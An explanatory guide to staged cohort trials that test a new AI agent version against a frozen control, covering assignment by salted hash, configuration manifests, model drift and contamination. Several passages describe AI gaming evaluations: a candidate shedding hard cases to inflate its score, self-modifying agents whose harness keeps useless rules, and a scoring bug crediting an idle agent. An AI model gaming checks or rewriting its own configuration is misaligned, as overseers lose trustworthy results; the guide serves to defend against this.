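# Staged trials of AI systems against a frozen control

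## What is a staged cohort trial, and why run one after offline tests?

A staged cohort trial tests a new version of an AI system on real work before that version takes over. For a limited time, the operator gives the new version a small, fixed share of users or cases and gives an equal share to an unchanged copy of the current version. The operator then compares their results and decides whether the new version should replace the current one. The method borrows from the randomised experiments that websites run on their visitors and the gradual releases that software engineers use to keep a faulty update from reaching everyone at once.

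The candidate is the new version being tested. The incumbent is the version in service when the trial begins, and the frozen control is a copy of the incumbent that stays unchanged for the whole trial and runs alongside the candidate. An arm is one side of the comparison, including everything assigned to it, and its cohort is the people or cases assigned to it. A stage is a period in which each arm's share of the people or cases stays fixed.

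### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a company has 200,000 customers and uses a refund agent built on a language model. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and sends the money back if company policy allows. To keep the arithmetic simple, each customer sends one request during each stage. The current agent, or incumbent, succeeds on 80% of requests. The developers have built a candidate that does better on stored requests from last year, and they want to know whether it will also do better on this year's.

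Before the candidate serves any customers, the company freezes both versions and writes down what counts as a success, how much the candidate may spend, what would end the trial early, and who can end it. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, asks for both an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop, because a stop condition doesn't protect anyone if nobody has the power to act on it.

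Stage 1 lasts seven days. A fixed rule, usually a hash of the customer's identifier, assigns 1% of customers, or 2,000 people, to each arm. The remaining 196,000 keep the ordinary service and are not part of the comparison. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a similar layout at Uber, with 1% of users given the new feature, 1% used as controls and 98% untreated. The feature and control groups grow together over the following days. They are kept equal in size to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which figures pooled from groups of shifting proportions can show the opposite result from the figures within each group.

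If the incumbent performs as it has before, the control will succeed on about 1,600 of its 2,000 requests. Suppose the candidate succeeds on only 1,200. The company ends the trial and carries out a rollback, which means returning all traffic and settings to the incumbent. The fault has caused 400 extra failed requests. Releasing the candidate to every customer at once would have caused 40,000.

Limiting the bad version to a small share of customers protects the rest, but it also makes the fault hard to see unless the company counts results separately for each version. With 1% of customers on the bad version, the company's overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.8%, which could be normal weekly variation. *Canarying Releases*, a Google chapter on releasing software, gives a similar example in which a version fails on 20% of requests but raises the overall error rate by only one percentage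 point because it receives 5% of the traffic.

If stage 1 shows nothing alarming, stage 2 puts 5% of customers, or 10,000 people, in each arm for 14 days. The trial then ends, regardless of the results. The evidence may show that the candidate should replace the incumbent or that it has a clear fault, but often it will show neither. In that case, Lonkar would keep the incumbent, just as after a failure, but record the two results differently, because developers need to know whether they have a bad version or too little data.

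### What live work adds to offline tests

Offline tests come first because they are cheap, harm no customers, and can include rare attacks that might not turn up in three weeks of ordinary requests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, recommends starting with replays of known failures, then moving to simulation, and then to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a mistaken payment moves no money. The agent receives real inputs only after these tests, first without the power to act on them and then in a small live release.

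The earlier steps cannot fully supply real inputs. Test environments differ from the working service, as Google notes, and tests rarely cover every scenario, so some defects appear only under real traffic. A customer may ask about two orders in one message, or attach the wrong receipt and insist it is correct. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends limited rollouts even for features that have passed a full set of pre-release tests, partly because people ask questions that the testers did not think of.

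Performance defects typically appear only when a service is busy, so an agent that answers promptly in the sandbox may time out on a busy Monday morning while waiting for the order database. This is a reason to run a trial on live traffic that includes busy hours.

Tools are even harder to imitate. A payment provider may reject a request that its test copy accepted, or accept it twice. Engineers can generate artificial traffic, but Google warns that this can be dangerous on a billing system, which might start charging real cards. Engineers can block the dangerous path during the test, but then the test doesn't cover that path, which makes up most of a refund agent's job.

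Offline tests also don't show how customers would respond to the candidate, because stored conversations contain only replies to the old agent. A customer who receives a polite refusal may drop the matter or dispute the charge with a bank. If the candidate's refusals are shorter and colder than the old agent's, disputes can double while the offline correctness score stays the same.

This case for live trials rests more on engineering experience and argument than on measured failure rates. Google reports that most of its incidents follow the release of new code or settings, which is a good reason to be cautious about any change, but that figure comes from conventional software. Lonkar argues that an agent can pass a benchmark and still fail under production load, clash with its tools or cause effects that nobody can undo. He tested his framework only in a statistical simulation and does not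 claim to have validated it on a real agent. Neither source gives the rate at which agents pass good offline tests and then fail on the job. A trial can be worthwhile even if that rate is low, because giving the candidate 1% of the work has little downside if it is sound and greatly limits the harm if it is not.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Several other methods expose a new version to real work, and engineers use their names loosely. The methods differ in whether the new version's output takes effect and in what the operator can compare it with.

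| Method | Effect of the new version's output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None: the operator records it | The incumbent's output on the same requests |
| Canary release | Real, for a small share of traffic | The rest of the service, or the same service before the change |
| Standard A/B test | Real, for the treatment group | A randomised control group, usually analysed once |
| Staged access | Real, for chosen customers | None |
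| Staged cohort trial | Real, within hard limits | A frozen control with a cohort assigned by the same rule |

In a shadow run, both versions answer the same request, so a difference between their answers cannot come from a difference between customers, as it can in a live trial. Zhou recommends shadow running for high-risk uses in medicine because the new system's mistakes reach no patient. But a shadow run doesn't show whether the candidate's payment would have gone through, and in a longer conversation the customer's second message replies to the incumbent's first answer, not the candidate's. Copying requests can also distort measurements. For example, if the two versions share a cache, a store of recently used data, the incumbent's requests fill it and make the candidate look faster than it is.

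Lonkar nonetheless suggests that for an agent that can change records or set off outside processes, a shadow run or human approval of each action may be more suitable than live execution. This advice applies to a refund agent, so it is a reason against the trial described above. The company can resolve most of this conflict by doing a shadow run first and then a live trial, the order that Qi and colleagues give. The shadow run catches gross errors without affecting customers, and a ceiling limits the money at risk in the live trial. If a single wrong action would be intolerable and no ceiling could contain the harm, the company should follow Lonkar's advice and not run the live trial.

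Google defines a canary release as releasing a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result, with the rest of the service as the control, and describes the process as effectively an A/B test. A cohort trial is a strict kind of canary under that definition. In an ordinary canary, the rest of the service is not a matched sample, and engineers may keep changing it. Many canaries split requests rather than people, so one customer can use both versions in the same afternoon, and the first version's answer can affect what the customer asks the second. *Canary Release*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, puts the proper length of a rollout at minutes or hours. That is long enough to catch a crash, but a customer wrongly refused a refund may not complain for two weeks.

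Some canaries have no simultaneous control, because the operator replaces the old version outright and compares the service before and after. Google considers this risky because time is one of the largest sources of change in the figures. A Monday release, for example, compares a business day with a weekend. Refunds also vary by season, so a candidate that starts just after Christmas will handle many more requests to refund unwanted gifts than the incumbent did in November.

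A standard A/B test has a proper control: visitors to a website see the old page or the new one at random, and analysts examine the results when the test ends. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from their staged rollout by purpose. An A/B test measures whether a feature succeeds, in one fixed stage, while a staged rollout checks whether a feature has broken something, over several stages that engineers monitor continuously with statistics designed for repeated looks. The owner of a refund agent needs to know both, so the cohort trial combines a randomised control with stages. It keeps the control group to the end, whereas in the Uber example the control group disappears on the fifth day, when every user gets the feature. The trial also needs protections that a web page test doesn't, because a refund agent can send money and pass difficult customers to a colleague.

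Of the practices that resemble a cohort trial, staged access looks the most similar but has the least in common with it as a measurement. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had just rated it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing every step. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the first users were a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers to follow within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the early limit to businesses was meant to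 give them the chance to address vulnerabilities. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported a day later that the model was reaching Business and Pro customers.

Releasing the model to selected users first makes sense as containment, because a failure in the first hours would have affected few organisations. But this selection also rules out a comparison. OpenAI picked those users for a reason, and the announced plan included no matching group doing similar work with the previous model over the same days. If the early users had reported fewer errors than everyone else, the cause might have been the model, their skill or their tasks.

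The evidence that OpenAI published about a week after the launch shows the gap. *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, offers testimonials and examples from early use, such as spotting discrepancies in financial statements. It also reports that on an internal test of risky computer tasks, run during training, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Only the test makes a comparison, and it did not involve live work. A cohort trial would have provided a comparison on live work, but it would have required OpenAI to choose the first users by lot, which the company had good security reasons not to do.

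### Four design rules

A cohort trial follows four rules because a random start alone doesn't keep the comparison fair for three weeks or limit what a faulty agent can do in that time.

- Membership is fixed: each customer stays in the arm where the assignment rule first put them, so that difficult customers cannot drift to one side and pass for a difference in quality.
- Duration has a cap: the trial ends on a date or at a number of cases set beforehand, so that an unproven candidate cannot become permanent because nobody got round to stopping it.
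- Effects have a cap: controls outside the candidate limit what it can do or spend, so that a single fault cannot cost more than the company agreed to risk.
- The candidate does no routing: its behaviour has no influence on which cases it handles or which ones count towards its score, because otherwise it could look better simply by shedding the hard ones (selection bias).

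## What has to be frozen in the control and in the candidate?

The four rules assume that the candidate and the control each stay unchanged for three weeks, which requires freezing more than the model. Lonkar divides an agent's configuration into six parts: the model, the prompt and policy settings, persistent memory, tools, orchestration (the code that decides each next step) and governance constraints such as permissions and spending limits. A change to any of them can change what the agent does. Zhou adds the documents that a system searches before it answers, because editing a help page can change the answers with no visible change to the code.

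### The configuration manifest

A manifest lists every part of a configuration in enough detail for someone to check later that nothing has changed. The refund agent's manifest would need at least these entries.

| Part | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version name, or a hash of the files if the company runs the model itself | The provider points a general name at a newer version |
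| Prompt | The full text, with templates and examples | A colleague edits a shared template |
| Memory | A copy of the stored lessons on the first day | The agent adds to them as it works |
| Tools | Descriptions, permissions, interface versions, error messages | The payment provider updates its interface |
| Retrieval data | A copy of the policy documents and their search index | Someone rewrites a help page |
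| Orchestration | The code, including timeouts, retry rules and the parser that reads the model's output | A routine software release |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the model's word choices are), length limits, random seed if available | A software library changes a default |
| Serving software | Versions of the server, its libraries and any filters | An automatic update |

Experiments suggest that even the entries here that look minor can change how an agent behaves. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, ran an agent on simulated retail customer service and translated the documents it reads into Chinese, one at a time. Translating only the tool descriptions cut the share of runs that broke down from 9.8% to 0.65%. Chen limits the result to that set-up, and an effect of language reversed in a second task domain. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward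 Agentic Governance*, studied how agents respond when a forum user challenges a post. When they changed only the forum's name in the prompt, the share of challenges that Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer ranged from 43% to 98%.

To build the manifest, the company saves each part as a file and runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the prompt produces a different string. The manifest lists each file with its hash, and a hash of the manifest itself gives the arm a single identifier. The software attaches this identifier to every request so that an analyst can tell which configuration handled it. Lonkar wants the trial's record to include the candidate's and incumbent's hashes, the start and end times, the amount of traffic, any alerts and the reason for any rollback.

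A script should recompute the hashes every night and after every restart, and treat a missing file as a failed check. Chen likewise counts a source in the study's own archive as verified only if the file is present and its hash matches.

The company should also check that the two manifests differ only where the developers meant to change something. Chen's software ran a similar check before admitting an arm to the experiment. Each translated document had to match the approved translation byte for byte, and every other document had to be the English original.

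The company can hash only files it can read. If the refund agent calls a model over the internet, the manifest records which version the company requested, and the company has to trust that the provider supplied it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish hashes for the versions behind their own agent tools. The manifest should therefore mark each entry as verified or only declared. For a declared model, the company can send the same 200 stored requests every day and track the success rate. Individual answers will vary because of sampling, but a sudden jump in the rate is a reason to investigate.

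### Drift behind an unchanged name

Many providers offer an alias, a general name that points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, so two people who use the same alias on different days may be using different models. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. The agent declined 32% of challenges on a Reddit forum about building computers under the default alias, which pointed to Claude Opus 4.6, and 7 to 11% when pinned to Opus 4.7.

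The 32% comes from a small sample, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way, and the gap was close to zero on Moltbook, the other forum site in the study. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the system prompt and the scaffolding (the agent loop, tool wrappers and message templates around the model) rather than to the model version. Their figures don't settle this, because the main comparison used the same scaffolding for both versions, and Opus 4.7 declined about as often inside the agent (7%) as when they called it directly (8%). They describe their breakdown of the causes as diagnostic because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Their advice to pin the version, the alias, the scaffolding and the prompt holds whichever cause was larger.

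A planned upgrade can be just as hard to judge from a narrow test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined challenges more often than GPT-5.4, by an average of 28 percentage points across nine forums. The difference was 50 points on one Reddit forum but only 3 on the computer-building one, so an operator who tested the new version only on computer questions would have seen almost no change.

Pinning a model's version may not be enough either. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that chooses among 11 ways of answering and adapts to the verdicts of a judge, in this test OpenAI's GPT-4o. Liu measured how far habits learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones, with zero meaning no carry-over. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18. Eight runs in June, with the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o, all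 gave exactly zero.

Liu concludes from the results that OpenAI silently updated the model, but a later test weakens this inference. Both batches had reached GPT-4o through a proxy, a company that passes requests on to OpenAI. When Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June through another service, asking for the same version, the strong effect came back. If OpenAI had changed that version for everyone, the later runs should have given zero too, unless OpenAI had changed it back. A fault at the first proxy, or a different model behind it, would explain the results at least as well. Whatever the cause, the operator has the same problem, because the results reversed while the name in the manifest stayed the same.

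### Why the control must run at the same time

Pinning reduces drift in the model, but it doesn't prevent seasonal swings in refund requests or changes at the payment provider. Suppose the incumbent succeeded on 80% of requests in November, and in January the candidate succeeds on 78% while a frozen control succeeds on 76%. The candidate would look worse than the incumbent did in November, but with 10,000 customers in each arm, it would have resolved 200 more requests than the control over the same weeks.

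*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak a before-and-after test can be. In the system it describes, an agent that fails at a task writes itself a new rule, and separate software (the harness) decides whether to keep it. Where possible, the harness replays up to three past failures and up to two protected cases (sessions where some part of the agent's work had gone well). It keeps the rule only if the result improves on at least one failure and nothing gets noticeably worse.

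When a task can't be replayed, the harness runs a forward trial instead. It applies the rule, monitors the next three sessions and compares their failure rate with the earlier rate. The harness keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. If there is no earlier record, the harness uses 100% as the earlier failure rate.

With that assumption, one clean session out of three is enough to keep a rule. Suppose a failure occurs in half of all sessions and a rule has no effect on it. The chance of at least one clean session in three is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so the useless rule will probably stay. Even if the harness used the true earlier rate of 50%, the rule would pass whenever two or three sessions happened to be clean, which is half the time.

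The forward trial also has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. This gap is serious because 211 of the 383 rules that the replay test rejected had improved the original failure but harmed something that used to work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the harness rejected no rules. The tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two tests, but a filter that rejects nothing gives little protection. Tayebati and colleagues call the forward trial materially weaker. To evaluate the harness as a whole, they used a matched baseline with the same model, prompts, tasks and task order.

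A simultaneous control cancels out only what affects both arms equally. If the candidate uses a new model and the control an old one, an unannounced update to either model affects only one arm, so the company still needs pinned versions and daily checks. The arms also need to cover the same hours. Chen reused two arms from an earlier period. One of them differed from a newer arm by 1.1 points, but Chen reports this only as an observation, partly because the arms ran in different periods.

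### How a control changes without anyone editing it

Two arms that run at the same time can influence each other through anything they share, most clearly memory. If the candidate notes that a certain courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, and the control reads that note, the control improves too and the measured difference shrinks. A wrong note is worse because it harms both arms, so the harm doesn't show up in the comparison. To prevent this, each arm should get its own read-only copy of the stored lessons as they stood on the first day. Facts about a customer's own case, such as a refund already paid, must stay current in both arms, or the agent might issue it twice.

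A shared cache can do the same damage faster. If it looks up answers by question alone, the control may give its customers an answer that the candidate produced. The company can prevent this by labeling each stored answer with its arm as well as the question, and by starting both arms with no stored answers. The arms should also have separate limits on calls to the model provider. Otherwise, a candidate that makes ten calls per request may use up a shared limit and cause the control's requests to time out.

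Learning jobs are easy to forget because they run in the background. Many teams collect successful conversations and use them as prompt examples or training data. If the candidate's conversations enter that collection during the trial, the control starts to imitate the candidate. The company should label every conversation with its arm and keep both arms' conversations out of any data used to update the control until the trial ends.

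Scoring can itself contaminate a result. Chen found that a scoring function in a widely used agent benchmark works out the expected result by resetting the database and carrying out the correct solution in it, and never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again. Chen's software scored each episode after the session had ended, so it read the correct solution from the database and credited it to the agent, and even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

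Chen corrected the scores by replaying every recorded tool call against a clean database. Overall success across 4,320 episodes fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and because the error had inflated some scores more than others, the top-scoring agent dropped to third.

To guard against this, the company can score a saved copy of the final records instead of the live database. It can also easily apply two of Chen's checks to a refund agent: an agent that does nothing must fail, and scoring the same cases in a different order must give the same verdicts.

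### Why the candidate must stay fixed too

The candidate also needs to be kept from changing itself during the trial, because, as Lonkar argues, it would then no longer be the system that passed the earlier tests. Each new version should count as a new candidate, unless the operator has separately justified a method for testing a system that learns as it works.

An average over a whole run can hide a decline, as it did in one run by Tayebati and colleagues. They compared an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without the harness, on a set of app-based tasks scored from 0 to 1. The agent with the harness was 0.017 ahead in the first quarter of the tasks but 0.016 behind in the last, while the average number of rules in force grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the harness's test individually. Over the whole run, the agent with the harness was 0.004 ahead, a difference too small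 to distinguish from chance. A company that relied on the average might have adopted the version running on the last day, which was probably worse than having no harness.

The company should remove the candidate's permission to write to its own prompt, stored lessons, tools and code, because instructing it not to change itself is not enough. The candidate can still propose improvements, as long as it writes them to a file that neither arm reads and the company holds them for a later trial.

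If a frozen candidate differs from the control in several ways, a trial can show that the combined changes work but not which of them made the difference. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, Wu and Hsieh (2026) describe an AI system that designed improvements to the search ranking of a large online travel platform. The improvements did well offline, but the platform's usual live A/B test combined them with many other changes. Wu and Hsieh therefore make no claim about how these improvements alone affected real users.

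Their offline tests also show why removing part of a bundle is risky, since one change can depend on another. An earlier design had gained 0.118% over the original ranking model. Arranging the input data in a new way reduced that gain to 0.068%, so it looked like a failure. When the AI system also cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) to a fifth partway through, the gain rose to 0.159%. Each of these results comes from a single run.

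If the refund company tests a new model and a shorter prompt together and the combination succeeds, it should adopt both exactly as tested. To learn what each change contributes, it needs four arms: the old pair, each change alone, and both together. Four arms need twice as many customers as two, so the company should run them only if knowing this would affect what it does next.

### When something has to change during the trial

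A frozen control goes out of date as new scams appear, the refund policy changes, and engineers improve the service that the other 196,000 customers use. After a few months, beating the control would show only that the candidate is better than a system nobody uses any more. The problem is usually small in a three-week trial. The company can hold back optional improvements until the end, or test them as candidates of their own. A longer series of trials will eventually need a new control, and Lonkar requires a direct comparison between the old and new controls before the switch.

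A security fix can't wait three weeks. If an attacker can trick the refund agent into paying out money, leaving the control exposed for the sake of a clean comparison would be indefensible. The company should follow a rule that it wrote before the trial:

- Apply the same necessary change to both arms at the same time.
- Log the time, the reason, the person who approved it, and the manifest hashes before and after.
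- If the change could affect outcomes, restart the count and judge the trial only on cases that arrive afterwards.

Someone who hasn't seen the results should decide whether a change restarts the count. Otherwise, a team whose candidate is losing could use a minor patch as an excuse to start over. Replacing an expired security certificate wouldn't affect refund decisions if nothing was interrupted, so the count continues. A new filter that blocks suspicious messages could affect those decisions, possibly more in one arm than in the other. For example, if the candidate tends to quote customers' messages in full, the filter may stop it more often than the control.

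Restarting can discard most of a stage's data. If the company installs the filter after day 10 of the 14-day second stage, and requests arrive evenly, only about 2,900 of the 10,000 customers in each arm are still to come. The duration cap still applies, so the trial may end without an answer and the company may need to plan another. Restarting is still better than pooling results from before and after the filter, because the pooled results would describe a mixture of two systems.

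The rule doesn't cover a flaw that exists only in the candidate, such as a hole in a tool that the control doesn't have. Repairing such a flaw creates a new candidate, so the company should end the trial and start again.

A deeper objection is that freezing gives up one of the main advantages of modern AI. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) argues that language models can keep learning from users and new data, so a trial that forbids this tests an artificially limited product. The paper adds that fixing the model's parameters doesn't fix the system, because doctors and patients change how they use it. It proposes updating the whole system continuously while monitoring outcomes such as hospital readmissions. Medicine has a precedent in early-stage drug trials that adjust how they assign patients as results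 come in.

Rosenthal and colleagues say that a continuously learning system can serve as one arm of a controlled trial, so that the trial can estimate the effect of introducing it. Such a trial tests whether a service that updates itself in a certain way does better than the control, and the result does not certify whichever version is running at the end. For the result to mean anything later, the company has to freeze the updating procedure: what data it uses, how often it runs, what checks each update must pass and who can stop it. The medical review *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* likewise allows retraining partway through a trial, but calls for guards against overfitting (learning quirks of the trial's own data) and unintended drift. It warns that an unvalidated update may endanger patients.

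Rosenthal and colleagues also accept that the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits in high-risk uses such as surgical robotics, and in fully autonomous systems with no human in the loop. An agent that pays refunds without human approval belongs to the second group, so even by their argument it is doubtful whether it should learn during its own trial. A tool that drafts replies for staff to check would be better suited to learning during a trial.

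## How are people or cases assigned to the two arms?

The company needs a rule for assigning customers to the two frozen versions. If staff picked the customers, they might favour the easy ones. Software could assign customers at random on every visit, but then a customer could change arms between visits. Teams that run online experiments usually avoid both problems with a hash function, which the company already used to fingerprint its configuration files.

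### The assignment rule, step by step

1. Before the trial, generate a long random string, called a salt, and keep it secret.
2. Join the salt to the customer's identifier.
3. Run the joined text through a hash function and read the output as a whole number.
4. Divide that number by 10,000 and keep the remainder. This is the customer's bucket, from 0 to 9,999.
5. Look up the bucket. In stage 1, buckets 0 to 99 get the candidate, buckets 9,900 to 9,999 get the frozen control, and all the others get the ordinary service.

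Suppose the hash for customer 48213 is 7,302,680,037. The remainder is 37, so this customer gets the candidate on every visit. Real hash outputs are longer, but only the last four digits matter.

The same salt and identifier always give the same bucket. So the software can work out a customer's arm on each visit without storing a list of assignments, as *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014), which describes Facebook's experiment language PlanOut, adds that a standard hash function gives the same result on any platform. The refund agent and the payment service can therefore compute the same arm for a customer even if different teams wrote them in different programming languages.

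The rule is repeatable, but it still assigns customers randomly with respect to outcomes. A hash function scatters its inputs, so customers 48213 and 48214 will usually land in buckets far apart, and a different salt would reshuffle everyone. The company drew the salt at random, so each customer had the same 1% chance of landing in each arm, regardless of how patient they are or what they want refunded. Giving the candidate the 2,000 lowest customer numbers would be just as repeatable, but those are the oldest accounts, and long-standing customers may know the returns policy better.

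Chance also affects the size of the arms. A 1% share of 200,000 customers is 2,000 on average, and about 95 out of 100 draws will be within 90 of that number.

Some hash functions randomize better than others. *Randomization in Online Experiments* (Golyaev, 2018) tested hash-based assignment on two large industry data sets and found good results with MD5 and less impressive ones with SHA512. Two data sets are too few to show which function is better in general, but the company can easily test the one it uses. It can assign last year's customers to two imaginary arms a few hundred times, with a new throwaway salt each time, and compare the incumbent's success rate in the two arms. The rates should differ no more than expected by chance.

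### Why each trial needs a new salt

If the company reused its salt, the customers in buckets 0 to 99 would always be the first to use a new candidate. Suppose last spring's candidate wrongly refused many of them, and some now go straight to their bank when a refund is slow. They would all start this year's trial in the candidate's arm, so the old version's mistakes would make the new one look worse. Reusing the salt would also unfairly expose the same 2,000 people to every untested agent.

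Experimenters call this a carryover effect. PlanOut reduces the risk by using two hashes. The first divides users into many permanent segments, such as 10,000, which the operator assigns to experiments and reuses when they end. The second includes the experiment's name and splits the assigned users between arms, so people who shared an arm in one experiment are spread across the arms of the next. Kohavi and colleagues, who study online experiments, call this local randomisation. According to *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments*, the only disadvantage they identify is that each experiment needs its own control group, which a cohort trial needs anyway.

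By contrast, *Statistical Properties of Exclusive and Non-exclusive Online Randomized Experiments using Bucket Reuse* (2020) describes a simpler system in which all experiments share one salt and one set of buckets. To reshuffle users, the operator has to stop every experiment and introduce a new salt. A company that gives each trial its own salt never has to do this.

Giving each trial its own salt also makes it possible to separate the effects of simultaneous trials. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure*, report that Google evaluates almost every change that might affect its users, including changes to its ranking algorithms. With so many experiments, some often have to share users. If the refund company tested a new help page with the same salt and buckets, every customer in the candidate arm would also get the new page, and the company couldn't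 separate the two effects. With different salts, about the same share of each arm gets the new page. Two trials that both change the refund agent still need separate customers, because one customer can't have two agents.

PlanOut builds its salts from experiment names, which anyone on the team can guess. That is fine for testing the colour of a button, but not for a system that handles refunds. A customer who knew the salt and heard that the candidate gave generous refunds could keep opening accounts until one was assigned to the candidate. The candidate and the team that built it shouldn't have access to the salt either.

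The company should draw the salt only once. Otherwise, someone could try 20 salts and keep the one that gave the candidate the easiest customers. If the company records a hash of the salt on the first day, the salt can stay secret during the trial and an auditor can later confirm that nobody swapped it.

### Enlarging the cohorts without moving anyone

Stage 2 needs five times as many customers in each arm, and everyone from stage 1 has to stay in the same arm. The candidate arm therefore fills from bucket 0 upward, and the control arm fills from bucket 9,999 downward.

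| Stage | Candidate | Ordinary service | Frozen control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 99 | 100 to 9,899 | 9,900 to 9,999 |
| 2 | 0 to 499 | 500 to 9,499 | 9,500 to 9,999 |

The newcomers in both arms come from the ordinary service. If the control had started in buckets 100 to 199 instead, the candidate arm would have taken over those buckets as it grew.

*Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) describes another method, which the shopping company Wish originally used. One hash decided whether a user entered the experiment, and a second hash with a different suffix decided the arm. The refund company could do the same, admitting 2% of customers in stage 1 and 10% in stage 2 and splitting them equally between the arms. This also keeps earlier customers in the same arm, but using two ends of a single scale is easier to check by eye.

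Both arms should grow at the same time. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, a web catalogue of faults in online experiments, warns that starting or pausing one arm separately will probably bias the results, because that arm misses everyone who came in the meantime. If the control grew on Monday and the candidate on Tuesday, only the control would get Monday's new customers, who bring complaints from the weekend.

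Because everyone stays in the same arm, about 2,000 of the 10,000 customers in each arm in stage 2 have already dealt with their version once, and that experience may affect how they behave. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* generally favors launching a new version of an experiment on new segments over modifying a running one, because modifications often cause problems in the analysis. But moving the earlier customers would be worse here, since they would bring their experience of one agent to the other. The company can keep them where they are and also report the roughly 8,000 newcomers in each arm separately.

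### Choosing what to assign

The hash works on any identifier, so the company could assign requests, conversations, customers or organisations. A hospital could also assign clinicians. Assigning larger units gives people a more consistent service and reduces spillover, where what happens in one arm affects the other. But there are fewer of them, so the trial has less statistical power, meaning it is more likely to miss a real difference.

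| Unit | Consistency | Spillover | Statistical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A retry may reach the other version | High, because one customer uses both | Highest |
| Conversation | Good within one chat, not across chats | High for customers who come back | High |
| Customer | The same version on every visit | Some, through families and forums | Slightly lower |
| Clinician | The same for the clinician, not always for the patient | Some, through colleagues | Much lower |
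| Organisation | The same for everyone inside it | Usually little | Lowest |

Assigning each request separately can give one version credit for correcting the other's mistakes. If the candidate wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may try again and reach the control, which grants it. The control then gets an easy success only because the candidate failed.

The unit also determines which effect the trial measures. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* gives the example of hiding the comment box under a Facebook story until the reader clicks. If Facebook assigns each viewer-story pair separately, everyone sees some boxes hidden and others visible, and the experiment measures the effect of hiding one box. If it assigns viewers, some people see every box hidden, which might change how many stories they read. If it assigns stories, a hidden box reduces comments from everyone, and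 later viewers may react to the lack of comments. The refund company wants to know how customers fare when the candidate is their only agent, so it should assign customers.

Even then, customers can influence each other. If the candidate pays whenever someone mentions a damaged box, the news may reach a shopping forum, and customers in the control arm will start mentioning damaged boxes too. A couple who share an order may each write in from their own account and get opposite answers. The company can keep the couple in the same arm by hashing a household identifier, but it can't put everyone who reads the forum in one arm.

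*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a more elaborate method for networks of connected users. The software divides the population into two parts, then uses hashing to assign whole clusters of users to arms in one part and individual users in the other. If the two parts give clearly different estimates, spillover between users is a likely reason.

Sometimes the change being tested determines the unit of assignment. Google Cloud describes experiments on operating system kernels, the core software that every program on a machine shares. Because the kernel is shared, Google assigns whole machines, typically 1% of its fleet to each group.

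The loss of power can be severe. Suppose the 200,000 refund customers belonged to 100 shops with 2,000 customers each, and the company assigned whole shops. Stage 1 would compare one shop with another, and if the candidate's shop did better, either the agent or the shop could be the reason. Each arm of Stage 2 would have 10,000 customers but only five shops.

### Assigning clinicians at Penda Health

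*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinical officers, the practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. The trial therefore compared AI help with none, not two versions of an AI system.

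Randomising patients would have biased the comparison because clinicians learn from the tool. In an earlier Penda study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. In the other group, where the software ran silently, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians would have applied the better habits they learned from the tool to control patients too, making the tool look less useful than it was.

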